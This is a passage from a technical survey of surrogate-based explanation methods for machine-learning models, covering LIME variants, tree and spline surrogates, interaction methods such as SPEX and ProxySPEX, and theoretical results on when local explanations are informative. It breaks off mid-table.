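Trees suit masks better because they split on yes-or-no questions, and each entry in a mask already answers one. A tree with three leaves exactly reproduces the spam filter that flags messages containing both "free" and "prize", and another three-leaf tree does the same for the filter that flags messages containing at least one of them. A linear surrogate gives the two filters the same weights.

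LIMEtree, one of the tree-based alternatives that Shrestha and colleagues list, fits a single tree to several classes at once, whereas LIME needs a separate surrogate for each class. The user can inspect the tree, read rules from it, or ask which parts to remove to change the prediction. For images, LIMEtree can query f on every possible mask and give each mask its own leaf, so the tree is guaranteed to match f exactly on those masks. An image split into three patches needs 8 leaves, and one split into ten needs 1,024. A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read, but a program can still search it for correct answers about removing patches. The guarantee does not extend to binned tabular data, because rows that share every bin can have different outputs.

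Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate:

1. They fit an ordinary tree to f's outputs on the perturbations.
2. They rewrite the tree as a small neural network, with one unit for each split and one for each leaf.
3. They replace each hard split with the smooth function tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold and γ sets how sharp the split is.
4. They adjust the splits and leaf values to reduce the surrogate's weighted squared error.

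These are the average R² values for their four-layer neural network:

| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
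| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural decision tree beats the linear surrogate on seven datasets and loses clearly on Ames Housing. The ordinary tree loses on both datasets where the linear surrogate does well, as expected, because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. If f is the sum of ten independent, uniformly distributed features, a tree that splits each feature in half has 1,024 leaves and an R² of only 0.75, while a linear surrogate fits f exactly.

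The neural decision tree fits better, but its explanations were less similar across repeated runs than the linear surrogate's on all eight datasets. The difference was small on most datasets, but on handwritten digits the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for the tree and 0.98 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, though that helps only a user who runs the method many times and compares the results.

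They also prove that the surrogate's gradient changes smoothly as the input moves. However, the proof covers a single fixed surrogate, whereas the method fits a new one for each input. On four of the eight datasets they tested, the method's explanations of neighboring inputs were less similar to each other than those from the linear surrogate.

### How HF-LIME works

Shrestha and colleagues' HF-LIME combines a different sampling method with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which build a curve from straight pieces.

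1. Pick a random direction from the input x, by drawing a bell-curve number for each feature and scaling the list to length 1.
2. Pick a distance r and move that far from x. The density of r is proportional to K(r)·rⁿ⁻¹, where K is the Gaussian kernel and n is the number of features. The second factor allows for the greater room on larger spheres. A maximum radius, which would contain 99.9 percent of the samples without the limit, turns the neighborhood into a ball.
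3. Query f at each of the resulting perturbations.
4. Build hinge functions from the perturbations. A hinge max(0, xⱼ − t) is zero up to the knot t and then rises in a straight line. Its mirror image is max(0, t − xⱼ).
5. Fit a weighted sum of the hinges, g(z) = β₀ + Σ β_q h_q(z).
6. Add up the coefficients β_q that belong to the same feature, and report the totals.

Steps 4 and 5 run together. According to an earlier version of *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), MARS first adds terms one after another, which tends to overfit, and then removes those that contribute too little to justify the extra complexity. Every observed value of every feature is a possible knot, so 1,000 perturbations of 13 features give up to 13,000 possible knots. MARS can also multiply hinges together to represent interactions.

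For |x| at 0, two hinges with a knot at 0 are enough:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The first hinge is max(0, x) and the second is max(0, −x). With both coefficients equal to 1 and a constant of 0, the surrogate is |x| and its R² is 1, compared with 0 for a line.

### Results, and where the gain comes from

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five datasets: wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver patients. On each dataset, they explained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network using six kernel widths, for 90 combinations in total. They measured RMSE on 50,000 samples drawn from the ball. On average, HF-LIME's RMSE was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's.

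Better sampling, without a curved surrogate, accounts for nearly three quarters of that reduction. The comparison included LEMON, a 2023 method that keeps the linear surrogate and changes only the sampling, drawing perturbations from the same kind of ball. LEMON's RMSE was 47 percent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32 percent lower than LEMON's.

Averaging the published results by kernel width shows that the two gains behave differently:

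| Kernel width | Gain from sampling (LEMON against LIME) | Gain from hinges (HF-LIME against LEMON) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 21% | 28% |
| 4.0 | 69% | 22% |
| LIME's default, ¾√n | 56% | 17% |

At a width of 0.1, hinges nearly halved the error, but the error was already small there, so the average reduction was only about 0.014 on the probability scale, compared with about 0.047 at a width of 1. Hinges reduced LEMON's error by an average of 47 percent when the black box was a random forest, 26 percent for naive Bayes and only 23 percent for neural networks, which are the usual reason for wanting a curved surrogate.

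Part of the gain from sampling probably comes from the choice of test points. LEMON and HF-LIME are tested on the distribution they were fitted to, while LIME's surrogate is tested on points unlike many of those it was fitted to. LIME's RMSE is above 0.5 in 14 of the 90 combinations. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 would have done better in those cases, because every probability is within 0.5 of that value.

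LIME's default width is hardly local. On the breast cancer data, which have 32 features, a typical perturbation is 24 units from the input, while two randomly chosen patients would be only about 8 units apart if the features were independent with a variance of 1. For naive Bayes at this width, LEMON and HF-LIME both have an RMSE of 0.001, almost certainly because the classifier returns nearly the same probability throughout the neighborhood. LIME's RMSE is 0.513.

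Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME consistently has the lowest RMSE across all datasets, models and widths. In their table, however, LEMON has a lower RMSE in two cases, both for neural networks. On wine data at a width of 0.1, LEMON scores 0.007 and HF-LIME 0.008, a trivial difference. On breast cancer data at the default width, LEMON scores 0.228 and HF-LIME 0.287, which is 26 percent higher. Another five results are ties. With enough hinges, HF-LIME could copy any linear surrogate, so its larger error on the breast cancer data probably comes from overfitting or from having too few terms, as a linear function of 32 features needs at least 32 hinges.

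The average gain is still convincing, since HF-LIME has the lower error in 83 of the 90 combinations. But it shrank as datasets were added. The earlier version, with only the first three datasets, reported a 37 percent reduction against LEMON. The study does not include a comparison with hinges fitted to LIME's own samples, which would fully separate the two causes. Its evidence of stability is also limited, because it measures how much RMSE varies between inputs, not whether a repeated run returns the same explanation.

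### Whether people can read the result

Shrestha and colleagues state that MARS is roughly as interpretable as linear regression, but they did not test this on users. Its formula is longer. A MARS surrogate with one pair of hinges for each of eight features has 16 coefficients, eight knots and a constant, while a linear surrogate has eight coefficients and a constant. In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who saw eight plain weights predicted the model's output worse than people who saw no weights. A graph might work better than a formula, since a sum of single-feature hinges can be drawn as one bent line per feature. Products of hinges would need a surface for each pair of features.

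Neural decision trees are harder to read as rules because their splits are soft. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say a user can still trace a path from the root to a leaf and read the rules along it, but their experiments set γ to 1. At that setting, a feature 0.5 above a threshold gives tanh(0.5), or 0.46, where a hard split gives 1, so the input partly follows several paths at once. In their illustration with two features of the wine data, softening the splits without further training produced irregular decision regions. The original tree's rules therefore do not describe the softened surrogate, and further training moves the splits again.

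Direct evidence about users is scarce. In a pilot study of LIMEtree, eight people, six with a background in machine learning, saw pictures containing three objects and had to say how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence in another. They answered 25 percent more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, though with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. All eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use, but rated reading explanations off the tree by hand as difficult or very difficult. The ratings suggest that people can find an explanation easy without understanding it well.

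### One number per feature

Several of these methods avoid the problem of readability by reducing the curved surrogate to one number per feature, so that the output looks like LIME's. For |x| at 0, this discards everything the curve added:

| Surrogate | R² | Number shown for x |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | Slope of 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.94 | Slope of 0 |
| Tree with three leaves | 0.75 | Slope of 0 |
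| Mixture of two lines | −3 on new points | 1 or −1 |
| Two hinges | 1 | Sum of coefficients, 2 |

The quadratic fits far better than the line, but a user who sees only its slope at the input would again conclude that x does not matter. For any black box, if the perturbations are independent across features and symmetric around the input, adding squares and products leaves the fitted slopes at the input unchanged, so all of the improvement in R² comes from terms that the user does not see.

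In other cases, a curved surrogate can give a more accurate slope than a linear one. For f(x) = x³ at 0, with normally distributed perturbations of standard deviation 1, a linear surrogate has a slope of 3, while a cubic one recovers the true slope of 0. A quadratic's slopes can also differ from a line's when the perturbations are not centered on the input. Duell and colleagues adopt LIME's perturbations, which they describe as centered on the average of the data. The reported slope may therefore be more accurate than LIME's, but it still describes the curve at only one point.

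HF-LIME's totals are harder to defend, because they are not slopes. The line f(x) = x between −1 and 1 can be written with hinges in more than one way:

- max(0, x) − max(0, −x), whose coefficients add up to 0
- −1 + max(0, x + 1), whose only hinge has a coefficient of 1

Both formulas give the same output at every point, so they have the same fidelity, yet x has no effect according to one and an effect of 1 according to the other. The total for |x| is 2, although its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The totals also stay the same whichever side of a knot the input is on, even though the slope on that side may have the opposite sign.

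Reporting the slope on each side of the input would avoid this. For |x| at 0, the user would see −1 on the left and +1 on the right. For f(x) = x, they would see 1 on both sides, however MARS had written the formula. This requires two numbers per feature instead of one, and it still leaves out any knots farther from the input.

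## Surrogates with interaction terms

Some researchers keep the weighted sum and add visible terms for combinations of features, such as one for "never" and "fails" together. The obstacle is that, with n features, the number of possible groups of d features grows roughly as nᵈ.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All groups of one to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 21,699 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 79 million |
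| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.3 trillion |

Each group adds a coefficient to estimate, so a method for long inputs must find the important groups without trying them all.

### Adding a few groups at a time

An early answer was Mahé, which Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Perturb the input and query f, as LIME does.
2. Fit a small neural network to the results.
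3. Look for features with strong weights into the same unit of the network's first layer. The unit's response is nonlinear, so features that meet there can interact. Rank these groups by the strength of their weights.
4. Fit a linear surrogate and freeze its weights. Then add the groups one at a time, each with its own small network trained on the remaining error.
5. Stop when new groups no longer improve the fit noticeably.

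The user first sees the linear weights, then one more group at each level, along with the R² reached so far. For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the linear surrogate of a sentiment classifier had an R² of 0.62. Adding "not" and "bad" as a pair raised it to 0.75, and adding "not", "bad" and "bland" as a triple raised it to 0.92.

Tsang and colleagues compared errors on held-out perturbations for four networks whose inputs averaged 12 to 36 features. They measured error as one minus AUROC for the translation model and as mean squared error for the others.

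| Black box | Linear LIME | One group added | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-binding network | 0.0098 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Sentiment classifier | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Image classifier | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Translation model | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These averages leave out inputs where Mahé found no interaction, which were at most a fifth of the total. But Tsang and colleagues reported the neighborhood width at which Mahé did worst.

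They also asked crowdworkers to choose between LIME's explanation and a version with one interaction. For 65 percent of the 40 sentences, the majority preferred the version with the interaction. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, but an exact two-sided test gives about 0.08, so this is weak evidence even that people prefer the interaction. The method also does not guarantee that the groups it finds are the right ones.

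### The best fit up to a chosen order

Another approach includes every group up to a maximum size ℓ. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, define the coefficients E as the solution of a weighted regression:

minimize Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ E(T))²

The outer sum runs over all sets S of features that a mask could keep, and v(S) is f's output when the mask keeps S. The inner sum runs over all subsets T of S with at most ℓ features. The weight μ(S) sets how much each mask counts.

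With ℓ = 1 and Kernel SHAP's weights, the solution is the ordinary Shapley values. Faith-Shap uses the same weights for larger ℓ and requires the surrogate to match f exactly on the intact and empty inputs. The Faith-Banzhaf variant gives all masks equal weight.

Tsai and colleagues use a team of 11 people to show why the choice of index matters. Each person contributes 1 unit, each pair loses 0.2 units through friction, and a person working alone produces nothing. The whole team therefore produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191. An older index, Shapley-Taylor, gives zero to every person and every pair, because it scores individuals only by what they produce alone, which leaves the team's total of 0 to divide among the pairs. For a team of five, which produces 3 units, Faith-Shap predicts 2.84 and Shapley-Taylor predicts 0.

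All these indices require listing every group up to size ℓ. Kang and colleagues note that the standard benchmark for these indices covers at most 20 features. In their own tests, they could compute the indices for groups of four on inputs of up to 15 parts, for triples on up to 31 parts, and for pairs on up to 63.

### SPEX: finding the large terms without listing them

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles inputs of about 1,000 parts. It starts from the formula given earlier, in which f is a weighted sum of products of sⱼ's, and sⱼ is +1 if a mask keeps part j and −1 if the mask removes that part. Each product is taken over a group of parts and is a parity function, equal to +1 if the mask removes an even number of parts in the group and −1 if it removes an odd number.

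Suppose a sentiment model gives a review these scores when a mask keeps or removes two of its words:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 3 |
| Only "never" | −1 |
| Only "fails" | −3 |
| Neither | 1 |

Each coefficient is the average of the scores after each is multiplied by its parity. For "never" (s₁), this gives (3 − 1 + 3 − 1)/4 = 1. For "fails" (s₂), it gives (3 + 1 − 3 − 1)/4 = 0. For the pair (s₁s₂), it gives (3 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 2. The constant is 0, so f = s₁ + 2s₁s₂. A linear surrogate keeps only the first term and has an R² of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

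This direct calculation needs all 2ⁿ masks. SPEX avoids that by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and that they belong to small groups. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Give each part a random string of eight bits. For each of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, build a mask that keeps a part if its string shares an odd number of ones with that string. Query f on all 256 masks.
2. Transform the 256 outputs as in the example. This gives 256 sums, or bins, and each of the 2ⁿ coefficients falls into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.
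3. Find out which group that coefficient belongs to. Switch a chosen set of parts in all 256 masks, from kept to removed or the reverse, and query f again. The coefficient changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the group's parts. Repeating this with other sets produces a sequence of signs that identifies the group.
4. Subtract the coefficient from the other bins that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. Repeat until no more groups appear.

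SPEX runs the procedure with three independent assignments of strings, so two large coefficients that share a bin in one assignment are likely to fall in different bins in another.

Switching one part at a time in step 3 would identify any group but take 1,000 rounds for 1,000 parts. SPEX instead switches sets of parts taken from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communication, and needs only 55 rounds. The code also tolerates some wrong signs, which occur when smaller coefficients in the same bin interfere. With Kang and colleagues' settings, basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

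Even so, an input of 1,000 parts takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries, and an input of eight parts takes 16,128. Kang and colleagues point out that short inputs don't need the decoding, because it is feasible to fit a Lasso to all small parity terms.

### How SPEX compares with linear fits

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. They used a small classifier, DistilBERT, on movie reviews and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on two question-answering datasets. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table shows some of the results, including those for the better of two linear methods and for the highest order of Faith-Banzhaf they could compute.

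| Data | Parts | Linear | Faith-Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (words) | 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

SPEX beat the linear fits in every row, though by only 0.04 on the DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. On HotpotQA, Faith-Banzhaf did better than SPEX for inputs of 16 to 63 sentences.

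SPEX's advantage also depends on the number of queries. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, compared methods using at most about 5,300 masks for an input of 100 sentences, where the full version of SPEX would use 31,488. With this few masks, SPEX often did worse than Lasso and became competitive only near the maximum. When the task was to find the parts whose removal changes the output most, SPEX beat Lasso only on the movie reviews.

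### Are the important interactions few and small?

The clearest evidence about the size of interactions comes from the short inputs, where Kang and colleagues could fit every group up to size four. Under uniformly random masks, the R² of a fit that includes every group up to a given size is roughly the share of f's variance that comes from those groups.

| Largest group allowed | Reviews, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
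|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Each increase in group size explains less additional variance than the one before. For HotpotQA, though, groups of five or more may account for as much as 16 percent of the variance, so "low-order" describes the sentiment classifier much better than the question-answering model.

It is harder to tell whether the important interactions are few. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX's surrogates had an average of 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words. But SPEX looks only for isolated large coefficients, so the small number of terms is partly a result of the method. The R² of 0.71 means that 29 percent of the variance lies in terms that SPEX missed or estimated badly, and there could be very many of these. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026),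 which studies how fine-tuning changes the interactions in language models, also found that only a small fraction are large and that most are close to zero.

Butler and colleagues report a third regularity, which they call hierarchy, in which the smaller subgroups of an important group are usually important too. They took the largest terms for 20 inputs from two tasks, removed one member at a time from each group, and checked whether the remaining group was also among the largest terms. On average, this was true in more than 80 percent of cases. They first ran SPEX on each input until R² exceeded 0.9, so the result applies to inputs that a sparse surrogate can fit well.

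### ProxySPEX: trees as an intermediate step

ProxySPEX exploits the hierarchy to reduce the number of queries:

1. Query f on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs.
3. Convert the trees into parity terms.
4. Keep the largest terms, and refit their coefficients if that lowers the error in cross-validation.

Step 3 is exact. For example, suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails", and returns the four scores in the earlier table. With "never" present, the scores with and without "fails" are 3 and −1. Their average is 1 and half their difference is 2, so this branch is 1 + 2s₂. With "never" absent, the corresponding scores are −3 and 1, so the branch is −1 − 2s₂. The average of the two branches is 0, and half their difference is 1 + 2s₂, which is multiplied by s₁. The result is s₁ + 2s₁s₂, as before. The terms from different trees are added together.

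Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they grow one split at a time. Here, splitting on "never" already reduces the error, and the second split then captures the interaction between the two words. In a pure exclusive-or, splitting on either word alone doesn't reduce the error, so the tree may never make the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions made of ten random groups of five, without their subgroups.

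They tested ProxySPEX on four datasets:

| Data | Parts | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| DROP | 256–512 words | Llama 3 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | Llama 3.1 |
| Captioned photographs | 60–85 image patches and words | CLIP, which matches images with text |

(The main text gives both Llama models 8 billion parameters, but the appendix names a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for both datasets.)

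On average, ProxySPEX had about 15 to 25 percent higher fidelity than Lasso. Lasso's R² leveled off as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX's kept rising. This is expected if interactions are present.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries on the reviews and the photographs. Overall, it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. On these two tasks, about 200 terms matched the fidelity of much longer lists.

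A tenth of SPEX's queries is still a lot. The smallest budget in the tests was about 700 masks for an input of 60 parts and 9,200 for one of 512. ContextCite, the linear method for documents described earlier, often used 32. If each query costs money and only a few sentences matter, a linear fit to whole sentences may still be the better choice.

### Successors in 2026

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of f. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP. The interaction indices are linear, so the index for f equals the index for the trees plus the index for the trees' errors. ProxySHAP computes the trees' index exactly and can estimate the index for their errors from the same masks. It also extracts interactions from deep trees much faster than ProxySPEX, because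 its computation does not grow exponentially with tree depth.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interactions with lower error, often by orders of magnitude, than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP. The comparison measured the accuracy of the interaction indices, not how well a surrogate predicts f's outputs. In many of the tabular tests, the black box was itself a set of boosted trees, which favors a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate on other kinds of model.

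The correction for the trees' errors helps mainly with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, Thies and colleagues recommend it only if the number of masks queried is far above nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest groups considered. For triples among 300 words, that means far more than 90,000 queries. They also found that a regression with explicit interaction terms was competitive with trees, and sometimes better, when there were few enough terms to fit.

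This work does not establish how the methods perform on the largest language models. The fidelity tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their one trial on a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, covered a single prompt.

### What a user can do with 200 terms

Few people could read 200 terms. Parity terms are also harder to use than plain weights, because the effect of removing one word depends on every term that includes that word.

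Converting them into terms that apply only when all of a group's words are present makes them easier to read. If z is 1 for a word that is kept and 0 for one that is removed, the "never fails" example becomes

f = 1 − 2z₁ − 4z₂ + 8z₁z₂

Each word lowers the score on its own, and the two together add 8. But converting one parity term for five words produces up to 32 terms of this kind. It also amplifies noise, so Kang and colleagues search for parity terms first.

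Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. SPEX does not earn the top grade on any of them, although Yu helped develop it. Sanchez and Yu write that researchers find the interactions it identifies between words and phrases hard to interpret, and that it has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

A program can easily search 200 terms. Butler and colleagues use an optimization program to find the set of parts whose removal would change the output most. They also used ProxySPEX to decide which of 96 attention heads, which are components of a language model, to disable. The model was more accurate on a history test after this than when they used a linear surrogate to choose the heads. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX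 to find the interactions that a large tabular model relies on and adds the most frequent ones to a simpler model that people can read directly.

A person can also test just the largest terms. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92 percent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a large interaction among both occurrences of that word, "pulling" and "lever".

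Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, then replaced words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but changing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence than a score on masked text, because the altered prompts are ordinary English. It shows that SHAP's explanation was incomplete, but not that all four words are needed, since the post reports no test in which only "pulling" and "lever" change.

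### Text with half its words missing

The R² values for SPEX and ProxySPEX come from masks that remove each part of the input with probability ½. A mask removes about 200 words from a 400-word review and almost never leaves more than 240. The software fills each gap with a placeholder for an unknown word. Classifiers and language models rarely receive such text as input, so some of the interactions may describe how f responds to gaps rather than to an intact review.

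These neighborhoods are also far from local, and a high R² over them does not guarantee a good match near the original input. When nothing is removed, every parity function equals +1, so f's output is the sum of all the coefficients, and many small omitted ones can add up to a large error. In an extreme case, 1,000 omitted coefficients of 0.01 each account for only 0.1 of a total variance of 1 across random masks. R² is still 0.90, but the surrogate is off by 10 at the original input. Users should therefore check the error separately at that input and on masks that remove only a few words.

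Perturbations can be made more natural by replacing features instead of removing them. Tsang and colleagues did this for some of their models, using replacements from the same category, and the trolley example uses synonyms for the same reason. But replacement tests something different from removal, because a synonym preserves most of the meaning that a mask would delete.

Interaction terms can reveal that two passages in a prompt repeat each other, but not that a passage repeats something the model learned in training, because masking the prompt does not remove what is stored in the model's weights. Trinh and colleagues studied this second kind of repetition.

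## What a surrogate can prove about a model

Every surrogate described so far, whether linear, curved or built from interactions, is based on a limited number of the black box's outputs. A loan applicant who receives a surrogate explanation usually wants to know about other outputs, such as the score they would get next year with a higher income. Two mathematical results limit what the applicant can conclude. One concerns what a correct explanation reveals about the rest of the model, and the other concerns how many decisions an outsider must see to check whether explanations are correct.

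### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from what the recipient already knows. (A newer version of the paper has the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) Suppose the recipient knows that the model f belongs to some set F, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. The prediction for the input x₀ narrows this set, and the explanation E may narrow it further:

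F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it leaves the two sets equal. An explanation can also rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at its splits, so learning that it is zero at x₀ rules out only the trees that split exactly there.

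They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n inputs at random and flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and average the quality of the match over many draws:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with a single function has a complexity of 0, because that function is as likely to disagree with each random label as to agree.

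For example, let n = 1 and let x be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Suppose the recipient knows that f is a straight line with f(0) = 0 and a slope between −1 and 1. Whichever label x receives, one of these lines goes a distance of |x| from 0 toward it. That distance averages 0.5, so the complexity is 0.5. An explanation that reveals the slope leaves only one line and reduces the complexity to 0, so it is informative.

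### The slope of an arbitrary smooth function

Now suppose the recipient knows only that f is differentiable and stays between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at x₀ is then never informative. The proof shows that any pattern of outputs for other people is compatible with the explanation:

1. Take any differentiable function g with the right prediction at x₀. It may have any values for the other people in the sample.
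2. Draw a ball around x₀ that is small enough to contain none of them.
3. Replace g with f in the inner part of the ball, and join the two smoothly in the outer part.

The patched function matches f's prediction and gradient at x₀ and g's outputs for everyone else. The set can therefore fit random labels just as well after the explanation as before. The same is true of the set of all polynomials, because a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any list of points and still have the required gradient at x₀.

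A function can also mislead in this way while looking simple from a distance. Take

f(x) = −x + 0.01·sin(200x)

This function stays within 0.01 of the falling line −x, but its slope at x = 0 is +1. From that slope, a user would expect f to rise by 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, but it falls by about 0.5. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for all sets of "noisy" lines like this one, however small the permitted noise.

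### What a limit on curvature adds

The gradient at x₀ becomes informative if there is a limit β on how fast the slope can change. The tangent's error at a distance |δ| from x₀ is then at most ½β|δ|². Limiting only the slope itself is not enough, because the function could still turn sharply just beyond x₀.

Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.40, needs 0.50, and learns that the score rises by 0.02 per $1,000 of income. The tangent predicts a score of 0.60 after a $10,000 raise. If β is 0.0005, in the same units, the error is at most ½ × 0.0005 × 10² = 0.025, so the applicant can count on a score of at least 0.575. If β is 0.01, the error could be as large as 0.5, so the slope doesn't guarantee that the raise would bring the score to 0.50.

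The definition gives only a yes or no, and any finite β counts as informative. The earlier one-feature example shows how little "informative" can mean. Suppose f(0) = 0, the slope stays between −1 and 1, and the explanation reveals that the slope at 0 is zero. The complexity was 0.5 before the explanation.

| Limit on curvature (β) | Complexity after the explanation |
|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | 0 |
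| 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.495 |
| None | 0.5 |

With β = 1, f(x) can be at most x²/2, which averages 1/6. With β = 100, the explanation still meets the definition of informative but rules out almost nothing. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open which values of β allow explanations that are useful in practice.

A developer can certify the explanation over a region instead of limiting the curvature of the whole model. The certificate consists of a radius r and a guarantee that, within it, the gradient changes by at most a stated amount per unit of distance. The bound on the tangent's error then holds within that radius, however f behaves elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that a certified gradient is informative for any differentiable function with bounded slopes.

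Testing points inside the region cannot produce such a certificate, since a narrow spike could lie between them. But some models allow an exact answer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree rejects an applicant without savings, and the advice in the explanation is to save 100 marks. According to the explanation card, this advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job might alter the decision. Anyone with the tree can read these conditions from its splits.

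The same paper connects stability with local fidelity for SHAP. Suppose that in some region each of d SHAP values depends almost entirely on its own feature, so that the variance left over after fixing that feature averages at most ε. Then some additive function matches f there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1. The condition can fail badly. In a model of heart disease, the SHAP values for age rose with age among patients similar to one person, but that person's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the age.

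### From gradients to LIME

Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient and prove no separate theorem about it. The framework of Han and colleagues implies that this approximation is reasonable when LIME uses small continuous perturbations. It is less reasonable for wide neighborhoods. For the wavy function above, Gaussian perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a fitted slope of almost exactly −1, which is the slope the function would have without its tiny waves.

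The negative result still applies to LIME, by a simpler argument. LIME queries f only at its perturbations, 5,000 of them by default. A smooth function can agree with f at all 5,000 and take any values at other inputs, and LIME would give both functions the same weights. Its explanation is therefore uninformative if the recipient knows only that f is smooth. The same argument applies to every method that relies on a finite number of queries, including the curved surrogates, even if the held-out R² is 1.

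The positive result also holds for Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation σ. The fitted slopes are an average of f's gradients over the neighborhood, so with d features they differ from the gradient at the input by at most βσ√d. A user who knows β can add this error to the tangent's error.

Masks differ because an input has only a finite number of them. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, if n is large enough for the random inputs to cover the grid. A similar argument works for LIME's weights over masks. But a comment with seven tokens has 128 masks, and LIME's seven weights and constant give only eight equations for the 128 outputs. Many different models satisfy those equations, such as the spam filters that get equal weights whether they need one word or both.

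### Other explanations, and a weakness of the definition

The pattern is similar for other methods, such as anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule such as "income above $40,000 and no defaults", and its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule to which the model gives the same label as x₀. A counterfactual is an input to which the model gives a different label from x₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
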